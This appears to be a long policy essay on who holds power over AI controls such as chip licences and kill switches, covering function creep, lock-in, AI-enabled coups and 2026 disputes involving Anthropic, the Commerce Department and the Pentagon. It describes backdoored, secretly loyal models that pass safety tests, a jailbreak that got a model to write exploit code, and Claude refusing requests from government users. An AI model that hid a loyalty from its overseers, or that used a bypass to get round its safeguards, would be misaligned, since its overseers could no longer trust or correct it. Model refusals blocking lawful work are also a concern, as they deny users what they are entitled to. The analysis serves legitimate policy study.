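- power over the key, meaning possession of the cryptographic key whose signature the control accepts;
- power over the trigger, meaning the power to decide that the control should act in a particular case;
- power over the information that the control collects about users.

A company that serves its own model online in effect writes the rules for its controls, decides when to use them, operates them and keeps the records. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Congress and the Secretary of Homeland Security would write the rule and the Secretary would decide when to use the switch, but the company would still operate it and keep the records. As one body gathers more of these powers, fewer people have to agree before it can act. Even one of these powers can be valuable. For example, Nvidia's location software can't stop a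 chip, but it shows the company roughly where more than 100,000 chips are.

### Misuse, function creep, abuse and lock-in

Misuse is any use of a control that breaks the rules for using it. An official who holds up a licence until the applicant pays a bribe is misusing the control, and so is a thief who signs licences with a stolen key.

Function creep is the use of a control for purposes beyond the one that justified it, and it can be legal. A parliament might introduce chip licences to stop smuggling, then refuse them to companies with unpaid taxes, and eventually to companies whose chatbots insult the president.

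Abuse of power means using a control to benefit its holder and against the people subject to it, especially to weaken opponents or stay in office. The tax condition is function creep but arguably not abuse, while the chatbot condition is both. A holder who also writes the law can make abuse legal, so checking whether officials followed the rules will not always reveal it.

Lock-in makes any of these hard to reverse. One definition quoted in *What is lock-in* counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Built-in controls could contribute to three kinds:

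- Lock-in to a supplier occurs when customers cannot afford to leave. A hospital that has built its software around one company's licensed chips may have to keep buying them, whatever conditions the company adds.
- Lock-in to a technical standard occurs when so many products and laws rely on a standard that nobody can replace it alone. If every AI chip accepts licences in one format, signed with one set of keys, a country that wants a different arrangement has to persuade chip makers and other governments to change too.
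- Lock-in to a ruler or a set of values occurs when nobody can remove the people in charge or change what they aim for. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition, also in *What is lock-in*, describes the extreme case, in which advanced AI is the world's single highest decision-maker and its values never change.

A new competitor can end dependence on a supplier, and new hardware can end dependence on a standard, but there may be no similar way to end lock-in to a ruler. Dependence on a supplier or standard also makes lock-in to a ruler easier, because if all of a country's computing runs through one company, a would-be ruler needs to seize only that company.

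### The function-creep argument against on-chip controls

Jai Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), argues that hardware controls would spread beyond their original purpose even if engineers solved every security and privacy problem. Vipra's example of this function creep is facial recognition, which police can introduce to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Once chips can report on their use and be shut down remotely, a government could easily monitor or stop any computing it found inconvenient, including ordinary business computing if it favours some companies over others.

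Companies could also extend the controls. Digital rights management software, which stops people from copying films or books they have paid for, tied customers to particular sellers and made some works impossible to preserve. Vipra expects temporary chip licences to give chip makers a similar hold over buyers, in a market that already has very few sellers.

The most original part of the argument is that the controls could still give added power over individuals and companies after they had stopped serving their original purpose. If a country that American controls target makes its own chips, the controls would no longer reach it, but they would still bind everyone who kept buying the controlled chips.

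Vipra's evidence comes from other technologies, since nobody has yet run AI chips under compulsory licences. It shows that function creep happens, but not how often. A location check also leaves much less room for function creep than a programmable device does. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), who designed one such device, FlexHEG, warn in *Interim Report* that governments could use forced firmware updates as a ratchet to impose ever more intrusive rules. The functions they list for its processor include limiting the size of a training run and withholding the finished model until the developer has shared its weights with other governments or with investors.

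Petrie and colleagues reply that the devices would go into data centres, not personal computers, so they would be of little use against ordinary political activity. They also argue that a determined government doesn't need such devices. It could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips, then order those companies to watch and control their customers. A chip that enforces a rule locally and reports almost nothing might protect privacy better than that.

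Without controls built into chips, a government can still control AI customers through cloud companies, but it needs the help of many employees, who can leak its orders, refuse them or carry them out badly. Built-in controls make repression easier because a chip enforces any rule with a valid signature, so the government needs only the cooperation of the people who write and sign the rule.

### The main argument, premise by premise

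The general case against central control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A control point reaches the most capable AI systems.
2. Its holder can change the rule without the consent of the people it binds.
3. Those people can neither leave nor inspect how the holder uses the control.
4. Therefore abuse could be both wide and lasting.

The first premise looks doubtful because so much computing escapes every control, which would make such controls a poor basis for world domination. Gomes reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, many of which people can run on their own machines. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips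 in about eight months.

A ruler may not need to reach everyone, though. The largest AI systems need large data centres, and according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A control over American data centres alone would therefore cover most of the computing used for the most capable systems, and the people who escaped it would mostly be running smaller ones. Rulers usually want to suppress opposition at home, where law-abiding newspapers and universities would be the easiest users to reach.

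Engineers can weaken the second premise by fixing a chip's functions permanently, or by requiring several governments to sign each change. Neither measure limits the licence office's reasons for refusing a licence. Those reasons are listed only in the office's own files, so it could start refusing licences for political reasons without any change to the chip.

Voters and courts may limit what the office does, but only for people who can vote or sue in the country that runs it. Vipra points out that all the most advanced chips contain some American technology, so the US government can impose hardware controls worldwide by making them a condition of export. A hospital in Brazil would then depend on US officials whom Brazilians cannot vote out.

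The third premise depends partly on the market, because users can leave if someone else sells comparable chips or computing without the control. The more oppressive a control becomes, the more customers a rival can win. Vipra sees some good in having separate AI industries in different parts of the world, since they would give buyers a choice and make it harder for a few companies to dominate. At present the choice is narrow. Gomes cites a count of cloud regions with AI chips (a cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company offers as one location). China and the United States had 49, and all other countries together had 52. The count doesn't show who owns them, and American companies run many of the regions abroad, so a customer who left an American control might have to accept a Chinese one.

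Open designs would let buyers inspect the chip, but they wouldn't show why the licence office refused a licence. Vipra notes that buyers also couldn't rule out that the United States also makes chips without the control for its own use.

The premises hold to different degrees for different controls, and they are closest to true for a programmable chip that must install updates and has no competitor. Where they hold, abuse could be widespread, but it wouldn't necessarily last, because an abusive government can still lose an election, a war or the loyalty of its own officials. Two bodies of work explain how advanced AI might weaken those limits.

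### Coups with very few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. The researchers argue that AI systems more capable than people at most kinds of work could make this cooperation unnecessary.

A head of government could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow only that leader's orders, and the change might look like modernisation. If nobody had specified how the systems should handle illegal orders, they might carry them out.

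People who control a model's training could also make it secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve its customers. The model would pass safety tests and act on its real instructions only when it had the chance, for example after an army had installed it in weapons. Since developers use existing models to help build new ones, the model might also pass its hidden loyalty on to its successors. Inspectors would struggle to find the loyalty because, like a model's refusals, it would not be stored as a list they could read.

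The third route is exclusive access. If only a few people inside a company or government could use the most capable AI for planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design, they could gain an advantage before outsiders knew the system existed. Companies already keep some of their most capable models for internal use, such as the research model that broke into Hugging Face. This isn't evidence of a plot, but it means a small group can have capabilities that outsiders cannot match or examine.

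Built-in controls could help with such a seizure. A licence office that approved large training runs for one project and refused them to its competitors would give that project exclusive access by law. If the software approving licences were secretly loyal to one person or group, they could decide whose chips kept working. But controls can also obstruct a coup. If a company's engineers and a court can each stop a model independently, a leader who wants to use it against the constitution again needs other people's cooperation.

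A coup of this kind would require AI that does the work of soldiers and officials reliably enough for someone to risk their life on it, and nobody else could have comparable systems. If four companies have models of similar strength, none has exclusive access, and a government that bought from all of them would be harder to capture through a hidden loyalty in one company's model. No such coup has happened, and the reason to take the possibility seriously comes from reasoning about why past coups needed so many people.

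### Whether a tyranny could last

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian government could rule the whole world for a very long time. He describes totalitarian governments as those that try to change human behaviour completely and turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. More than 100 million civilians died under such governments in the twentieth century, and the governments needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power.

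In extracts from a draft, published on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's rule ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is short-lived by nature or the world was lucky.

His answer is that a totalitarian system survives its founder only if the next leaders believe in it as firmly. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall behind in wealth and weapons. What they learn tends to weaken their belief in the system, and they may then dismantle it.

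Technology could remove this dilemma by solving the succession problem, for instance by extending a dictator's life or revealing which officials are only pretending to believe. World government could also remove it, because a regime without rivals can't fall behind them and its officials have no freer country to admire. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. The figure is a personal judgement, and Caplan added that anyone frightened by the chapter was taking it too seriously.

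*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than Caplan does, because most long-lasting tyrannies would eventually end. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, since Caplan's estimate is for rule lasting a thousand years, not for ever. The profile also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts even a tyranny that ends as an existential catastrophe if humanity could no longer recover a good future afterwards.

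*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how AI might completely solve the succession problem. A ruler's aims, or an entire constitution, could be stored in an AI system. Computers can copy digital information exactly and correct errors by comparing copies, so the aims need not drift as people's beliefs do from one generation to the next. Other AI systems could enforce them. If a dispute arose over what the founders had meant, the institution could restart a stored copy of the original system and ask it. Copies kept in many places would survive local disasters. The paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same aims for millions of years.

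That conclusion depends on two demanding conditions. Someone must be able to give an AI system exactly the aims they intend, which developers cannot yet do reliably, and the institution must have no serious rival. Holden Karnofsky made a related claim about societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that his main treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

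A participant in a forum discussion, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, objected on biological grounds that dynasties usually decay within a few generations, because the founders' children are more ordinary than the founders and marry badly. The reply was that a world government with advanced technology could stay ahead of such a slow process, perhaps by genetically engineering its subjects to be docile. The objection has little force against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument, which relies on stored copies rather than heirs.

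Chip controls would play only a small part in making a tyranny last, because they cannot choose a ruler's successor or make officials believe in the regime. *Stable totalitarianism* lists outside forces, internal resistance and changes in values as the pressures that ended earlier tyrannies, and chip controls could remove some of these. A government that controlled a worldwide licensing system could deny rivals and rebels the computing power they needed to compete with it. Ord notes that technology also helps rebels, for example through encrypted messages, and thinks either side could end up with the advantage.

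### The case for strong central control

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and humanity's strategy has been to hope that there are no black ones.

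Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments could hardly ban all three. If just one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would accept destruction. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, about 1.2 billion people today, or that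 world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, most ordinary remedies fail. Secrecy fails because other scientists make the same discovery, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Prevention would require both policing strong enough to catch almost every would-be attacker and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Bostrom illustrates this kind of policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. It would send sound and video to AI systems, which would alert an officer to suspicious activity. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

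Michael Huemer (2020) raises a similar worry about technology in general. He argues that making a tool more powerful for good purposes usually makes it more powerful for bad ones too, so continued progress leads towards a point where one person can destroy everything with few resources. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

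Bostrom's argument supports chip controls only if dangerous AI systems need large numbers of advanced chips. Restricting a material works when it is scarce, and these chips are much scarcer than glass. Licences could stop a system that needs thousands of them, with far less surveillance than the freedom tag involves. They would no longer help if the same system could later run on a laptop, and a government that took Bostrom's hypothesis seriously would then have to watch people instead. Chip controls might give governments more time to prepare, or they might accustom people to stricter control later.

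The protection also depends on letting nobody opt out, which makes abuse possible. A control that anyone can escape will not stop the one person in a million who would cause a disaster. Bostrom therefore concludes that a state refusing to install the necessary safeguards, even to protect its citizens' privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. He accepts that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress", and does not say whether the benefits outweigh this risk. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of disaster could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian.

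People disagree about how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uncontrolled technology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that central control would reduce this to 2% but add a 5% chance of lasting tyranny. Control would then be the better choice unless the tyranny were more than 1.6 times as bad as the catastrophe. A thousand years of oppression could easily be that much worse than a disaster from which people recovered within decades. If the catastrophe were extinction, many people would choose the risk of tyranny. Since nobody knows the real probabilities, people who agree about how bad each outcome would be can still reach opposite conclusions.

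A more practical argument for mandates is that private companies already have much of this power. Anthropic vets security specialists and Nvidia tracks foreign neoclouds without a mandate, and a law could give affected customers a right of appeal.

A mandate for built-in controls could restrain the companies that run AI systems, but it could just as easily add the government as a second powerful body without restraining them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order shutdowns and suspensions, but it would not stop a company from suspending customers for its own reasons. A mandate can also stop customers from avoiding a control by changing supplier, because the law would require that control in every product. Whether a mandate reduces private power therefore depends on what it forbids the holder of the control to do. AI safety laws have so far covered this much less than what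 developers must build.

### One chip licence, three holders

In a hypothetical country, every AI chip needs a new licence each week. The law allows a refusal only if someone has smuggled the chip or is using it for forbidden weapons research. One cloud company runs 20,000 of these chips, and its customers include a hospital and a newspaper that is investigating the security minister. The minister wants the newspaper's AI tools to stop working but cannot cut them off directly, because the licences apply to chips rather than customers. However, someone could pressure the cloud company to drop the newspaper by suggesting that the company's next licence renewal might be difficult.

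Suppose first that an independent court holds the signing key. Renewals go through automatically unless the ministry persuades a judge that one of the two legal grounds applies, and the company can answer the ministry's evidence. The minister would then usually be unable to carry out the threat. But a company that really was designing weapons could keep working while the judge considered the case. Judges also tend to trust the government on national security, so a well-prepared false accusation might succeed.

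If the security ministry of an elected government controls an AI company's weekly licence renewals, it can respond to a real danger within a week by refusing one. It can also use that power against a newspaper that relies on the company's AI, possibly without refusing anything. One telephone call may persuade the company to drop the newspaper, a small customer, to protect its other business, and the licence records will show only approvals. The company could sue, the newspaper could publish the story, and voters could eventually remove the minister. With four years between elections, though, the company might face more than 200 renewals before voters had the chance.

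Now suppose that the government cancels the next election, courts no longer reverse the ministry's refusals, and newspapers don't dare to report them. With the same key and no new hardware, the ministry can demand every cloud company's customer list as a condition of renewal, refuse companies that serve the opposition, and sign very large allowances for the government's own chips.

The cases differ in who must agree before a refusal, who can reverse it, and how long an abuse can continue. The chips behave the same way in every case, because they cannot detect whether a judge, an official, or someone who had the judge arrested applied the key. A chip could limit the damage by always permitting some basic work or by requiring several signatures, but requiring more signatures gives no protection against a government that controls all the signers.

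The court's key is therefore safe only while the government obeys the court. Judges who expected a coup could destroy every copy of the key to keep it from the new rulers. If the chips accept no other key, all of them, including the hospital's, would stop permanently within about a week.

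## Cases in which governments and companies used their control over AI systems

No country yet requires AI chips to have a weekly licence to operate, but governments and companies already control AI systems in other ways, and critics have accused them of abusing that control. In 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models and excluded the company from military work. In 2025 people inside xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, in ways that affected its answers to the public about politics.

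### How a rule about nationality shut down two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model with different safeguards, as were their 5.2 successors. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable was for the public, while Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

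At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Americans lost access too, although the order didn't cover them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or network address suggests where a customer is, but the rule depended on citizenship and residence status. It covered a French exchange student in Ohio but not an American in Paris. Anthropic could therefore comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

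A built-in nationality check would have let Americans keep using Fable. But Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access, and the company would have needed something like a passport from each of them.

The Commerce Department had the power to write, trigger and lift this rule, while Anthropic operated the switch. The department therefore needed the company to obey, but it didn't need its own control inside the models.

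### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government's account, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that the administration had imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

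Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions no such request. It describes a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

Anthropic later reported that three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the dispute, but the results are specific enough for others to check. They weaken the claim that the bypass created a danger that other models didn't already pose. They don't show that the government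 could have known this on 12 June, when it had a credible report about a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

The order can be defended as a legitimate security response. Officials had a warning from a company with a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and an attacker might have used the bypass before anyone finished studying it. InfoQ (2026) reports that Sacks said the administration wanted Fable back in general release as soon as possible after Anthropic fixed the problem.

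Later events fit this account reasonably well. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations while Fable stayed offline. Mythos was the less protected version, but only selected organisations could use it, whereas anyone could use Fable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government had in effect obtained a stronger built-in control without a law requiring one.

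Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for government research. Some of these promises continued existing work. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That aim is much broader than repairing one bypass. No published standard limited what the department could ask for before it restored the models.

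### Whether using a model online counts as an export

The department relied on export law, which lets it send a company an "is informed" letter saying, without public notice, that the company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. According to Rozenshtein, a law professor, it was also the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

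Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence work for certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to Canadians and Britons, and the letter didn't explain what military intelligence work the models made possible. The letter also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

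The main legal dispute is over what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein finds the model's weights the clearest candidate, because they are the technology itself and US law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as an export. But customers of an online service never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

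The government could argue instead that the model's answers are exports. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which could cover instructions for a hacking tool. Harvard Law Review argues, however, that the letter restricted the models themselves and named no particular answers. An answer nobody has requested is at most something a user might obtain, and the department's export bureau has written that potential access is not a "release" of technology.

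The broadest theory is that using the model is itself an export. According to Harvard Law Review, this is a considerable stretch, since a user sees only a reply and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. To support this theory, officials could point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this.

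Harvard Law Review argues that it would be strange to treat access to an AI model more strictly than access to ordinary software just because someone might laboriously copy the model's abilities. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, but export rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

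Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use, since the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to it. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but thinks a ban on all foreign access would require showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. On balance, the law best supports a control on weights, which would not have justified the shutdown, and gives only weak support to the theory that would have.

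Anthropic complied and negotiated with the department that had issued the order. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. Courts have limited power to intervene in such cases, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of agencies. Challengers must rely mainly on constitutional arguments and the claim that the department exceeded its powers.

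### How far the June order supports a charge of abuse

Some evidence suggests that the export order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had been in a public dispute with the company since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove it. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Just Security notes speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, which the department could have answered by publishing its reasons.

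But Hegseth didn't run the Commerce Department, and his pleasure at the order doesn't show why Lutnick issued it. A government that meant the order as punishment would also have had little reason to restore the models within three weeks.

The evidence that the process was arbitrary is much stronger. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who are not allies of Anthropic on regulation, called this use of export law "arbitrary, unexplained" and expected it to make companies delay new models, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

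According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders two days before the order. He also wanted the government to be able to block models found unacceptably risky in such testing, with protection against political favouritism. Congress has not yet created such a process, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create one for shutdowns, is still a bill.

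### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two restrictions

Hegseth's remark referred to an older dispute, in which the Pentagon objected to restrictions on Claude rather than demanding more. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which was already using Anthropic's Claude Gov models for national security work, had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the terms of use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

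In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him).

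If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should rule out these two uses than about the uses themselves. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. That is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. But the government's own lawyers usually make the first decision about what is lawful, so the Pentagon would largely be judging its own compliance with a promise to obey the law.

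On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

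The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws with different definitions and different routes to court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
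| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

### The August ruling of unlawful retaliation

Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. She also found that they had denied the company a hearing before acting, done more than the procurement law allowed and failed to give a reasonable basis for the designation. Anthropic lost its claim about the separation of powers.

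The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government retreated from this claim in court. Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before using it.

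Michael also wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as evidence that the company's speech was a reason for the designation. She found other official conduct hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Days before labelling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had considered a law that would have treated it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about contract wording, "I think we are very close here".

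Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, objects that this freedom isn't enough. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

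That uncertainty could justify removing Claude from military systems, but it doesn't explain the wider bans. A company that sewed uniforms for the army would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll, even though this would not have made weapons more reliable. These bans are the strongest evidence for a charge of abuse in the three cases, because they put pressure on Anthropic without reducing the risk that officials described. Lin blocked them, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

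### The September ruling and the dissent

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the exclusion. They began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as intended.

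The majority then had to decide whether training a model to refuse can count as "manipulating" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Anthropic read the whole definition as requiring a bad motive, since its list begins with sabotage and malicious acts. The majority held that "manipulate" has no such requirement and that the Act is about what a supplier does to a product. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

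The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to respond. It also concluded that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

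Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the central question of whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk under the Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she would not have read the Act's definition so broadly as to cover Anthropic. If she is right, the exclusion was unlawful whatever Hegseth's motives were, because the Act gave him no power to exclude a supplier that openly disagreed about contract terms.

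Anthropic develops that objection in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest a narrower purpose.

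The wording of the 2018 Act partly supports the majority. Congress wrote "any person" rather than "an adversary", and put "maliciously" before only one item on the list. But the majority's reading has few limits. Leading developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests, so under that reading nearly all of them manipulate their products. The Act's use would then depend heavily on the official who decides whether an exclusion is necessary and whether milder measures would do. Lin found nothing in the records before her to show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

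The factual basis also looks weaker in the California court's account of what are probably the same incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The disagreement about a military operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it, but Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection. These explanations reduce the concern but don't remove it, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to correct a refusal.

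Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had evidence that an update would be a new model, which the Pentagon could test first. The value of such testing depends on whether testers can find every refusal that might matter in a war, and the earlier difficulty of inspecting refusal training suggests they can't.

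The two courts agree more than their results suggest. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling's conclusions, and a supplier could meet the broader definition of a risk without meeting the narrower one. Their views of the motive are much harder to reconcile, since Lin saw retaliation for speech and the majority saw a failed contract negotiation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for the case to be reheard by the same judges or the full Washington court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. No later ruling had emerged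 by early December, so Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon work.

### A safeguard to one side and a threat to the other

The two disputed prohibitions were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. Claude Gov's monitoring could not send information to Anthropic or block requests. The Washington majority was worried instead about the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which stay in the model after delivery.

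If an officer asked such a model to compile files on thousands of protesters and it refused, Anthropic would regard the refusal as a safeguard against an abuse of power. The Pentagon, if its lawyers had approved the request, would see a supplier overriding the chain of command through a decision made months earlier. Both would be describing the same behaviour, so no technical test could settle which was right.

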